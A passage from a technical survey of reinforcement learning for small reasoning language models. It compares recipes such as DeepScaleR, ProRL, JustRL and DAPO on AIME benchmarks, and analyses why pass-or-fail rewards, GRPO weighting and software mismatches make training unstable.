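DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model became the standard test of this approach in 2025. Luo, Tan and colleagues released DeepScaleR, the first well-known success, that February. They trained the model on about 40,000 competition problems and raised its AIME 2024 score from 28.8% to 43.1%, above the 40.0% of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The run took 3,800 GPU hours and cost about $4,500. Luo and colleagues estimated that copying DeepSeek's procedure would have taken at least 70,000 GPU hours even at this size. They avoided most of that by starting from a distilled model and by limiting attempts to 8,000 tokens at first, then raising the limit to 16,000 and later 24,000.

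NVIDIA trained the same model for much longer and on more subjects, an approach it calls prolonged reinforcement learning, or ProRL. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) used 136,000 problems from mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and about 16,000 GPU hours. Average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on puzzles came only from correct formatting, because the original model had put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets.

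The training took eight runs, and the team intervened between them. Scores fell towards the end of the first run. In the third, answers suddenly became much longer because the model repeated itself and didn't stop, so the team began to penalise answers that never ended. The team also kept the KL penalty, but because it had begun to hold back learning, they periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained and restarted the optimiser.

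He and colleagues suspected that much of this machinery was unnecessary. JustRL, their December 2025 recipe, is ordinary GRPO in a single stage, with the same settings throughout, including the length limit. At each step the model makes eight attempts at each of 256 mathematics problems, and a simple program checks the answers. The recipe has no KL penalty, and its only refinement is "clip higher", with clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.28.

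Over about 4,000 steps, JustRL's training curve on AIME 2024 rose from 28% to 58% without collapses or long plateaus. The final evaluation gave a smaller gain, from 29.9% to 52.6%. The lower figure is the better one for comparisons, because He and colleagues used the same procedure for most of the other models:

| Model (all 1.5B, same starting model) | Attempts per problem | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of nine mathematics tests | Tokens, upper estimate |
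|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled model | – | 29.9% | 22.4% | 37.7% | – |
| DeepScaleR | 8 | 40.2% | 28.7% | 44.9% | 22 billion |
| ProRL, second version | 16 to 32 | 51.9% | 35.7% | 53.1% | 280 billion |
| JustRL | 8 | 52.6% | 38.8% | 54.9% | 140 billion |

The token estimates assume every attempt ran to the length limit. JustRL's attempts soon averaged 4,000 to 5,000 tokens, against a limit of about 16,000, so its true total is far lower than the estimate. He et al. list only 2.2 billion tokens for DeepScaleR, but its steps and batch sizes imply about 22 billion.

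JustRL concludes that it matched ProRL with half the compute. That is a fair reading, with two reservations. First, the factor of two assumes that ProRL discarded half of its attempts because they carried no training signal. Without that assumption, the two used about the same amount of compute. Second, ProRL's model was also learning programming, science and puzzles, while JustRL's practised only mathematics, the subject of all nine tests. JustRL does establish that a long run of plain GRPO can stay stable at this size. Such a run is still expensive for a small laboratory, since it took 32 GPUs about 15 days and used nearly nine million attempts.

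The same settings also worked on a second distilled model, OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B. Over 3,440 steps, its AIME 2024 score rose from 58.8% to 69.7% and its AIME 2025 score from 48.4% to 62.9%. On average, this slightly beat QuestA, a more elaborate method that uses parts of larger models' solutions as hints. But the second model's starting scores weaken the case against distillation. Before any reinforcement learning, it already scored higher on both AIME tests than the first model did after nine million attempts, so at this size, better solutions to imitate helped more than an entire reinforcement learning run.

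### When additions hurt

He and colleagues also tried adding two common techniques to the first run. They first added a length penalty, which lowers the reward as an answer gets close to the length limit. The AIME 2024 score then levelled off at 50%, compared with 55% for the plain recipe. When they also switched to a more lenient verifier, which accepts correct answers in unusual formats, the score levelled off at 45%.

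He and colleagues think the first result occurred because the penalty pushed the model towards short answers before it had learned what worked. Consistent with this, the model's choice of tokens became much less varied. The second result is more surprising, since a verifier that makes fewer mistakes ought to help. They suggest that a strict verifier may force the model to be more precise, but they didn't test this.

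These were single runs, and the lenient verifier was only tested together with the length penalty, so they can't show that either technique is harmful in general. NVIDIA's team added its penalty for endless answers to fix a problem that JustRL's model never developed. *Scaling Up RL* recommends keeping the KL penalty when the starting model can already reason well, but JustRL started from the same model and did well without it. Developers can reasonably start with the plain recipe and add a technique only when a run goes wrong.

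### Diminishing returns

NVIDIA's run eventually stopped improving. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training the ProRL model from step 3,000 in two ways. With the usual 16 attempts per problem, its average mathematics score rose from 61.7% to 62.0% in 134 hours. With 512 attempts per problem, it reached 62.6% in 98 hours and 63.0% in 174 hours.

With more attempts, the model is more likely to find a rare correct solution. If it succeeds only once in a hundred tries, 16 attempts will include a correct solution 15% of the time, and 512 attempts will include one 99% of the time. The team argues that the plateau came from too little exploration, not from a limit of reinforcement learning. The evidence for this is modest, since the advantage of 512 attempts was 0.33 percentage points over more than 10,000 test problems. That advantage is too consistent to be chance, but it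 is small for a method that He and colleagues estimate used almost five times as much compute as JustRL.

### Which gains hold up

Before ProRL and JustRL appeared, reported gains from reinforcement learning on small models were hard to trust. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested models trained by reinforcement learning from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model and found that most were not reliably better than it. The Open-RS paper, for example, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. In the retest, the three Open-RS models scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for the starting model, with standard deviations of about 5 to 8 points between runs. Two other models, FastCuRL and II-Thought, improved somewhat on AIME 2024 but much less on AIME 2025, a sign that their developers had tuned them to the older test.

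DeepScaleR was the exception, with clear gains across the tests. It scored 30.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 22.3% for the starting model. Its score on AIME 2024, 37.0%, was still six points below the published figure.

Models trained on written solutions held up better in the same study. This training raised the scores of OpenThinker2, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 12.3% to 53.0% on AIME 2024 and from 7.3% to 41.0% on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning still lacked a reliable recipe.

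Their study predates JustRL, but its measurements help in judging JustRL's result. The starting model's score varied by about 4.8 points from one run of the test to the next. Averaging over 32 runs, as He and colleagues did, cuts this to about 0.85 points. JustRL's gains of nearly 23 points on AIME 2024 and 16 points on AIME 2025 are far larger than that variation. The earlier study's conclusions about most of the early models were right, but its general pessimism about reinforcement learning that starts from distilled models no longer holds.

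### Starting without a distilled model

DeepScaleR, ProRL and JustRL all began with a model that had learned to reason by imitating a teacher. So did the other small models that He and colleagues list as leading examples. These successes show that reinforcement learning can improve a distilled model, but not that it can replace distillation.

After its early runs at 7 and 16 billion parameters failed, DeepSeek advised others to use large models for reinforcement learning without a teacher. Its later success with Qwen2-Math-7B contradicts the simplest version of that advice. The trained model scored 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 4.6% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version, and also beat it on AIME 2024.

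A model's initial knowledge seems to matter more than its size alone, because a model that almost never solves a problem has almost no successes to learn from. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested general-purpose Qwen2.5 models that another team had trained by reinforcement learning without distillation. The 7-billion-parameter version rose from 3.3% to 14.0% on AIME 2024, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version from 0.0% to 0.3%.

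Models with more mathematics in their pre-training do better. In *DeepMath-103K* (2025), reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 11.2% to 34.2% on AIME 2024, and from 4.4% to 23.5% on AIME 2025, a test that took place after the model's release. Better algorithms have raised scores further. In *FIPO* (2026), a Qwen2.5 mathematics model of the same size scored 22.0% on AIME 2024 with GRPO, 36.0% with DAPO and 40.0% with a new method. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's work, reports a much higher score of 56.4% for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, which the electronics company Xiaomi trained from its 7B base model.

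| 7B model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 22.3% | 18.1% |
| DeepMath-Zero-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning | 34.2% | 23.5% |
| FIPO | Reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 19.0% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 56.4% | 46.3% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B | Distillation | 55.5% | 39.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 69.8% | 52.3% |

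(The distilled model's AIME 2025 score comes from the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues.)

DeepSeek's distilled model and DeepMath's model both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so they make the closest comparison, and the distilled model scored more than 20 points higher. MiMo is the best evidence for reinforcement learning, since it matched the distilled model with no separate distillation stage. However, its base model dates from 2025, when solutions written by reasoning models were already common online and in training collections, and it could have learned from them during pre-training. DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B for its own experiment because that model came out in August 2024, a month before the first reasoning model. Its score of 22.3%, the lowest in the table, is the clearest measure here of what reinforcement learning does by itself.

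Combining the two methods works best. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), for example, applied reinforcement learning to an already distilled 7-billion-parameter model, starting with a limit of 8,000 tokens per attempt. The model got worse at first because it had learned to write longer solutions than that, and it took 1,000 to 2,000 steps to recover. When the limit was raised to 16,000 tokens, its AIME 2024 score rose from 55% to 62% within 500 steps and then levelled off.

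### Newer small models in 2026

Comparisons in 2026 have mostly ranked the methods in the same order. *Residual Advantage* (2026) reports three runs of each method on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, scored by the average over MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning alone, using REINFORCE++ (a relative of GRPO), reached 25.7%. Having a teacher grade the model's own attempts reached 27.5%, and following that with reinforcement learning reached 28.4%. The gaps are only a few times the variation between runs, but they are in the same direction as in the 7B results.

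Jayadas and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on a different task: answering questions by searching Wikipedia. This often takes several searches, with the first finding a name needed for the second. An earlier team had found reinforcement learning alone too unstable for this task in models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, so they added a larger teacher. Jayadas and colleagues used GRPO with no teacher, and each full run cost $120 to $140. In the best run, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 9.2% to 35.2%, averaged over seven sets of questions, only one of which the model had trained on.

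Part of this was learning to finish within the length limit, which many attempts hit early in training before giving an answer. The result also doesn't settle whether a teacher is necessary, because the starting model had already been through post-training, and its developers have not documented how they made it. Jayadas and colleagues didn't compare their runs with fine-tuning on written solutions either.

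Their most useful finding comes from comparing three reward rules. The usual rule gives 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, while the other two gave partial credit for overlapping words. After 180 steps, the usual rule had produced the worst model in all three repetitions, with an average of 27.1% exact matches, compared with 30.5% and 30.7% for the others, even though exact matches were all it rewarded. One of its runs later caught up with longer training, so the rule may just be slower. Jayadas and colleagues suspect that a model this small rarely gets an answer exactly right, so most groups of attempts receive only zeros.

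## Why pass-or-fail rewards make training unstable

Jayadas and colleagues suspected that all-zero groups, in which every attempt at a problem fails, were holding back their model. Such groups can occur in any run that compares attempts at the same problem, and the model learns nothing from a group whose attempts all get the same reward. Pass-or-fail rewards also apply one judgement to thousands of tokens, carry little information, and tend to make the model's attempts more alike. Some of these effects only slow training, while others can ruin a run.

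### Silent groups

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt. The chance that all $G$ attempts succeed is $p^G$, and the chance that all fail is $(1-p)^G$, so

$$P(\text{silent}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |

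The formula is symmetric, so a problem the model solves 99% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 1% of the time. A run can therefore lose the training signal from some groups early on because the problems are too hard, and later because they have become too easy.

A model's average success rate understates how often every attempt in a group gets the same reward. If a model solves half of the problems 50% of the time and never solves the other half, its average is 25%. If it solved every problem 25% of the time, only 10% of groups of eight attempts would get identical rewards, but here just over half do. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated from measured success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would get identical rewards.

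*DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that silent groups also shrink the gradient of the whole batch and make it more sensitive to noise. If 44% of the groups in a batch of 256 problems are silent, only about 143 problems contribute to the gradient, and the relative noise is about a third higher than if all 256 did.

When a group's answers all pass or all fail, the rewards provide no training signal, but a KL penalty in the training objective still affects the update in an unhelpful way. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. On these problems, the penalty dominated the update, so training mostly kept the model near its starting point.

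Do silent groups actually lead to worse models? *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's relative performance. That is weak evidence of cause, because a worse model naturally fails more problems. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, ran a cleaner test. They rewarded models only for producing an exact line from a film, and changed some models' initial success rates by fine-tuning them on the line beforehand:

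| Model | Success before reinforcement learning | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, fine-tuned on the line | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on the line | 42.8% | 100.0% |

The 1.5B model learned the task when it started with an 8% success rate, while the 8B model started at zero and learned nothing. This suggests that small models have trouble with pass-or-fail rewards mainly because they rarely succeed, and less because they are small, although reciting a line is much simpler than reasoning.

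### One score for thousands of tokens

Even when a group contains both successes and failures, GRPO doesn't identify which tokens caused an attempt to succeed or fail, and most tokens have little effect on the result.

Suppose that one token, the choice of method, decides whether an attempt succeeds. The update also raises or lowers the probabilities of all the other tokens, in effect at random. These random changes are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and the total noise grows with the square root of the attempt's length. An attempt of 5,000 tokens has ten times as much noise as one of 50 tokens, and averaging it down to the same level takes 100 times as many attempts. Real solutions have more than one decisive token, which reduces the problem, but longer attempts still generally produce noisier updates.

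Length limits also introduce errors. An attempt that reaches the limit before giving an answer usually counts as a failure, even if its reasoning was sound. Qwen2.5-32B scored 30% on AIME 2024 after the ByteDance team trained it with plain GRPO. Leaving the cut-off attempts out of the update raised the score to 36% and made training much steadier.

### How much information a result carries

Another way to look at the problem is to count bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the result of an attempt carries on average

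$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. A success at 1% is very informative (6.6 bits), but the model almost always gets a failure, which carries about 0.01 bits. The length of the attempt makes no difference.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines, argues that a model learns little from each attempt. The policy gradient multiplies the advantage by the direction that makes the attempt more probable. Because the model wrote the attempt itself, that direction contains no information about what the verifier rewards. All of that information comes from the advantage, and further calculation can't add any. The model therefore learns at most about one bit from an attempt, whereas it can learn something from every token of a written solution. For attempts of thousands of tokens, the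 company puts the difference at a factor of roughly 1,000 per token.

The company tested this argument by training Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each. That yields at most 320,000 bits, which a small number of parameters should be able to store. LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters, did as well as training the whole model, even in its smallest version, which had 3 million parameters. This result fits the argument, though it doesn't measure how many bits the model learned.

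The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* applies similar counting to the largest models. It estimates that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of storage per token of training text, so it is at least plausible that a model learns a few bits from each token of text.

The argument predicts results well when the task is pure memorisation. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a developer's blog post, describes 60 runs in which models had to learn random numbers. The results matched the prediction that a model can learn a number from one example if it is shown the number, but has to keep guessing if it is told only whether each guess is right.

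For reasoning, the measured gap is much smaller than the bit count suggests. In a later experiment, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy received a score for every token and caught up with the teacher in under 10 steps. The company estimated that this took 50 to 100 times less compute, partly because the copy could train on shorter attempts and smaller batches. Even this comparison favours per-token scores, since reinforcement learning had already found the behaviour the copy only had to learn.

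*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (July 2026) suggests that reinforcement learning works despite receiving so little information because the verifier's single bit is entirely about success, whereas most of the information in a written solution concerns wording and other details that don't affect whether the answer is right. The essay notes that reinforcement learning can bring strong gains in as few as ten steps, and that it beats fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts, even though fine-tuning gets a signal from every token. It also acknowledges that reinforcement learning can only make changes that take few bits, so the model must already be close to succeeding.

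This explanation is persuasive, though the essay reports no measurements. The bit count sets an upper limit on how much a model can learn from each attempt with a policy gradient, and Thinking Machines says that other kinds of reinforcement learning might extract more. But the count treats all bits as equally useful, so it can't be used to predict how much faster training will be with a dense signal. It also doesn't explain instability, because a weak but accurate signal would only make training slow.

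### Biases from the choice of weights

Some of the trouble comes from GRPO's own arithmetic. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sigma$. Bay and Yearick prove that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the update from one problem is then exactly

$$g=\sigma\,(\bar{s}_+-\bar{s}_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here $k$ is the number of correct attempts, and $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average directions that make the correct and the wrong attempts more probable, respectively. The formula leaves out clipping and the KL penalty. Without the division, the factor would be $\sigma^2$.

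For a group of eight attempts with one correct, $\sigma$ is 0.33, compared with 0.50 for an evenly split group. Dividing by $\sigma$ gives the first group 66% of the second group's weight. Without the division, it would get 44%, because the values of $\sigma^2$ are 0.11 and 0.25. The division therefore shifts training towards problems that the model finds very hard or very easy. On Bay and Yearick's large problem collection, it raises these problems' share of the total weight from 13.9% to 24.7%.

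Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), a 2025 variant, removes the division. This requires no extra computation and makes training directly optimize the average success rate. But GRPO's bias towards hard problems can be useful. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 artificial problems, GRPO improved performance on the hardest ones, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. A small model may therefore do better with the bias if most of its training problems are hard for it.

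The original GRPO also divides each attempt's contribution by its length. Each token in a correct answer of 500 tokens is then reinforced ten times as strongly as each token in a correct answer of 5,000. *HPO* (Sana, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a pull towards short correct answers and a weak penalty for long wrong ones. In the ByteDance team's runs, very long attempts often contained gibberish and repeated words, and dividing by length did too little to discourage them.

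Dr. GRPO changes this normalisation too. DAPO, the ByteDance team's version of GRPO, gives every token in the group equal weight, which added only one point on AIME 2024 but made training more stable. The drawback is that long attempts have more influence on each update, whether or not their extra tokens matter.

### Loss of diversity

Reinforcement learning can also make a model's outputs too similar to one another. The usual measure of variety is the entropy of the next-token distribution, $-\sum_j S_j\ln S_j$, where $S_j$ is the probability of token $j$. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token, and higher when several tokens are plausible. A rapid fall in entropy during training is called entropy collapse.

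The policy gradient causes some of this by itself. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 20% of the time, and fails the other 20%. Both methods always work. The average reward is 0.8, so both have an advantage of 0.2. In the simplest version of the update, each option's raw score rises in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.12 for A and 0.04 for B. Method A's score rises three times as much only because the model already used it three times as often, and every further update widens the gap.

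In the ByteDance team's first runs, entropy fell quickly and the attempts in some groups became nearly identical. Identical attempts get identical rewards, so more groups gave no training signal. The team then raised the upper clipping margin from 0.2 to 0.28, a technique called "clip higher", which kept entropy higher and added two points on AIME 2024. They left the lower margin alone because widening it would let training push the probability of unlikely tokens to zero.

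*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) links this instability to excessive fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and calculates that 85% of groups produced no gradient at the worst point of training. This initial fine-tuning, or cold start, can therefore help by raising the success rate but hurt if it goes on too long.

However, higher entropy isn't always better, because entropy also rises when a model rambles or produces gibberish. The ByteDance team treated that kind of rise as a fault.

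### When failures outnumber successes

With a 10% success rate and eight attempts, attempts with a negative advantage outnumber those with a positive one by about 4.7 to 1, according to a formula by Sana and colleagues. GRPO's weights still add up to zero, but lowering probabilities guides the model less precisely than raising them. Raising the probability of a correct attempt moves the model towards something that worked, while lowering the probability of a wrong one shifts it towards whatever else it might have written, which may be no better. It also discourages any sound steps in the failed attempt.

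Large negative advantages are riskier still because of how GRPO clips. Its formula caps the effect of a token whose probability has risen since the model wrote the attempt, but only if the attempt was correct. Suppose seven of eight attempts succeed, which gives the failed one an advantage of −2.65, and the probability of one of its tokens has since risen from 0.1% to 1%. The ratio of new to old probability is 10, so the token's term in the objective is −26.5. With a clipping margin of 0.2, a token's term in a correct attempt with an advantage of +2.65 is at most 3.2. Jumps in probability this large should be rare, but a few can distort an update.

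Sana and colleagues, at Huawei, propose hysteretic updates, which multiply all negative advantages by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find the causes of faults in mobile networks, then trained it with reinforcement learning at several values of $\alpha$:

| Method | Final reward | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=0$ (learns only from successes) | 0.71 | 16 |
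| $\alpha=0.2$ | 0.77 | 225 |
| $\alpha=0.6$ | 0.83 | 653 |
| $\alpha=1$ (failures at full weight) | 0.72 | 696 |
| $\alpha$ adjusted automatically | 0.84 | 686 |
| GRPO | 0.73 | 729 |

Without a penalty for failures, the model stopped reasoning and guessed. With the penalty at full weight, it did no better than with GRPO, although this version also omits the two divisions that Dr. GRPO removes. Penalizing failures at a reduced weight gave the best results.

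The automatic version sets $\alpha$ to the ratio of positive to negative advantages in the batch, with a minimum of 0.4. It needs no extra attempts, but the ratio becomes unreliable in small batches. Its gains over GRPO were also less consistent on Countdown, a game in which the model must reach a target number with arithmetic. With four numbers, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.54 after 200 steps, against 0.40 with GRPO, but it scored 0.58 with both methods after 1,000 steps. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still scored higher than with GRPO after 1,000 steps (0.65 against 0.58). For the 1.5B model the differences were small, and GRPO was slightly ahead at 200 steps. Hysteretic updates seem to speed up early learning more reliably than they improve the final model.

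### Collapse caused by software

A run can also fail for a reason unrelated to the reward. Developers often use one program to generate attempts quickly and another to train the model. The two programs round numbers differently, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, even with identical parameters. The training program then processes the attempts as if they came from the current model, when they came from a slightly different one.

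Small differences can add up over a long attempt, especially if they are systematic. If one program gives every token a probability 0.1% higher than the other does, their probabilities for a 5,000-token attempt differ by a factor of $1.001^{5000}\approx 148$. If the 0.1% differences go randomly in both directions, they mostly cancel, and the probabilities for the whole attempt typically differ by only about 7%.

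According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, differences too small to affect text quality can make training collapse, whereas older reinforcement learning systems for games tolerated much larger ones. The essay suggests that a language model is already so finely tuned when reinforcement learning begins that almost any consistent push in a wrong direction harms it.

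The standard correction multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's probability in the training program to its probability in the generating program. Thinking Machines used this correction in the LoRA experiments. It removes the bias in principle, but extreme ratios add noise, and clipping them brings some of the bias back.

Developers can check for this problem by comparing the probabilities the two programs assign to the same text before any update. If the probabilities differ, a better reward won't help. A model whose attempts all fail has a separate problem, which matching the probabilities more closely won't fix.

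### Two studies of the same small model

Evidence from models under 1 billion parameters shows why these causes are worth distinguishing. Alibaba's *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (July 2026) describes a model that converts images of document pages into structured text. The team applied the same GRPO stage to Qwen3.5-0.8B and to the 4-billion-parameter version. Later in training, the smaller model drifted further from its starting point, and the quality of its tables fell. The team gave up on direct reinforcement learning at 0.8B and used the trained 4B model as a teacher instead.

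The reward in this experiment averaged separate scores for text, tables and formulas, each between 0 and 1, rather than being pass-or-fail, so most groups would have had some contrast. The drift suggests that small models are sensitive to noisy updates on long outputs, whatever the kind of reward. But the comparison was preliminary, and size may not have been the only difference, because the team's recipe fine-tunes the 0.8B model on the whole dataset twice before this stage and the 4B model on only a fifth of it.

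Jayadas and colleagues used the same 0.8B model in their search experiments, and none of their nine runs diverged. The all-or-nothing rule led to the fewest exact matches after 180 steps and also produced the smallest gradients, so they describe the problem as a weak signal rather than instability.

The number of groups that produced no learning signal wasn't recorded, but it can be estimated from the other reported figures. Early in training, under 5% of attempts matched exactly, and each group had five attempts. At that rate, at least 78% of groups would have produced no signal under the all-or-nothing rule. At the later rate of 20% to 22%, at least 29% would have produced none.

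The main weakness of the models trained on the all-or-nothing rule was that they often failed to finish. On questions that need several searches, 22.8% of their attempts ended without an answer, compared with 12.7% and 5.0% under the two rules with partial credit. When they finished after two searches, the most successful number under every rule, they were right slightly more often than the other models. The all-or-nothing rule gives zero both to a wrong answer and to an attempt that never finishes, so it provides less incentive to finish.

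The study used only three random seeds per rule and one training corpus. If the rules were equally good, the all-or-nothing rule would still come last in all three comparisons one time in 27, and some rule would do so one time in nine. The team also picked each run's best checkpoint using the same questions they reported results on, which can inflate some scores more than others. Each group had only five attempts at a problem, so more attempts might have helped as much as a different reward.

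### Getting a signal from more groups

The most direct remedy for silent groups is to use larger groups. Bay and Yearick calculate that the average update reaches 95% of what an unlimited group would give after 11 attempts at a problem with a 50% success rate, and after 69 attempts at one with a 5% success rate. A fixed group size therefore gives too many attempts to problems of medium difficulty and too few to hard ones.

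DAPO's dynamic sampling instead discards groups whose answers all pass or all fail, and keeps generating until the batch is full of groups with mixed results. It was the last change the ByteDance team added to plain GRPO, and it brought the largest gain, from 42% to 50% on AIME 2024. Because the team added the changes one after another, each one's measured gain may depend on the order.

Dynamic sampling requires generating more attempts, a drawback that *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also notes. If 44% of groups give no training signal, filling a batch takes about 1.8 times as many attempts. For problems that the model solves 1% of the time, it takes about 13 times as many. The ByteDance team argues that training needn't take longer overall, since the slowest attempts determine the waiting time anyway, and their run reached the same score sooner.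 But dynamic sampling can't teach the model anything about problems it never solves. It also isn't always necessary, since JustRL succeeded without it, starting from a distilled model that already solved more than a quarter of its AIME problems.

A curriculum avoids some of the waste by choosing suitable problems in advance. For the OvisOCR2 project, the Alibaba team first ran the current model on candidate pages, then favoured those on which it sometimes did much better than its average. Such tests use up attempts, go out of date as the model improves, and can exclude useful problems. For example, a filter that drops every problem left unsolved after eight attempts would remove 66% of problems with a 5% success rate. When training covers several tasks, the share of silent groups can differ widely from task to task. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a method, MT-GRPO, that adjusts the sampling and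 weighting of tasks to compensate, and reports a substantial improvement on the weakest task.

Other methods try to learn from the all-wrong groups. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compared four of them on Qwen3.5 models of 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. Two needed no teacher. One based the update on how uncertain the model was at each token, and the other penalised confident wrong answers more heavily. Both scored close to the GRPO baseline. The other two methods trained on a teacher's solutions, which improved results on questions about images but lowered them on text and video.

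Partial credit reduces the number of groups that provide no training signal. In the experiment by Clay and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B reached 10% when the reward required the exact line, but nearly 50% when the reward was based on how close the text came. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem, which it initially solved 4% of the time. Training with the pass-or-fail reward raised this to 10%, while giving credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92%. Designing such credit for thousands of problems is much harder than designing it for one.

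A model given partial credit may learn to earn that credit instead of solving the task. A model that had already been fine-tuned on the film line did worse with the closeness reward than with the exact one, probably because near misses earned almost as much reward. In Jayadas and colleagues' study, one rule gave a reward of 0.1 for a wrong answer in the correct format. In the longest runs, that rule produced the highest training reward but the lowest rate of exact matches during training. They also cite a study of search models with 3 billion parameters or more in which credit for overlapping words backfired because the models stopped giving final answers. An earlier study at 7 billion parameters had found that such credit helped.

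Partial credit also requires that some wrong answers be better than others, as when a table has one wrong cell or a name is missing a word. But if the correct final answer to an AIME problem is 117, 116 is no better than 5.

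## The case for a teacher that grades the student's own attempts

If the correct answer is 117, a verifier gives 116 the same zero as a wild guess. A stronger model can often identify the step that led to 116. On-policy distillation uses this ability to train the student. The student attempts a problem, the teacher assigns a probability to every token the student wrote, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Supporters argue that this fixes the main weakness of each of the two older methods. Reinforcement learning gives only one score per attempt, and training on solutions written by the teacher doesn't cover the situations that the student's mistakes create.

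### How mistakes compound

During fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions, the student always continues the teacher's text. When the student writes alone, it will eventually make a mistake that the teacher wouldn't, and then has to continue from text unlike anything in its training data. That makes another mistake more likely. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analysed the problem for programs that learn to act by imitating an expert. Suppose a task takes $n$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost. If the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the expert reaches, then

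$$J_{\text{learner}} \le J_{\text{expert}} + n^2\varepsilon$$

The learner makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, and a single mistake may spoil all the remaining steps, of which there are at most $n$.

In some tasks, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the sequence length. Suppose each output is a yes or a no that depends on the previous one, so that one error makes every later output wrong until a second error cancels it. With an error rate of 0.1%, a formula that Ross and colleagues cite gives 0.05 expected mistakes over 10 steps and 4.7 over 100 steps, which is almost 90 times as many.

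Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each of these situations with the action it would take.
4. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones, retrain the learner, and repeat from step 2.

For a learner trained this way, the relevant limit is

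$$J_{\text{learner}} \le J_{\text{expert}} + u\,n\,\varepsilon$$

apart from a small constant. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong choice can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. As long as $u$ stays small, the extra cost grows in proportion to the length.

That condition requires an expert who can recover from the learner's mistakes. If one wrong step ruins the rest of the task, $u$ can be as large as $n$, and the advantage over plain imitation disappears. The learner must also be able to imitate the expert's recoveries, which a very small model may not manage. Song and Zheng treat both conditions as open questions for language models. The first formula describes the worst case. A student that has learned to check its work can recover by itself, so its errors may compound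 less.

### MiniLLM and GKD

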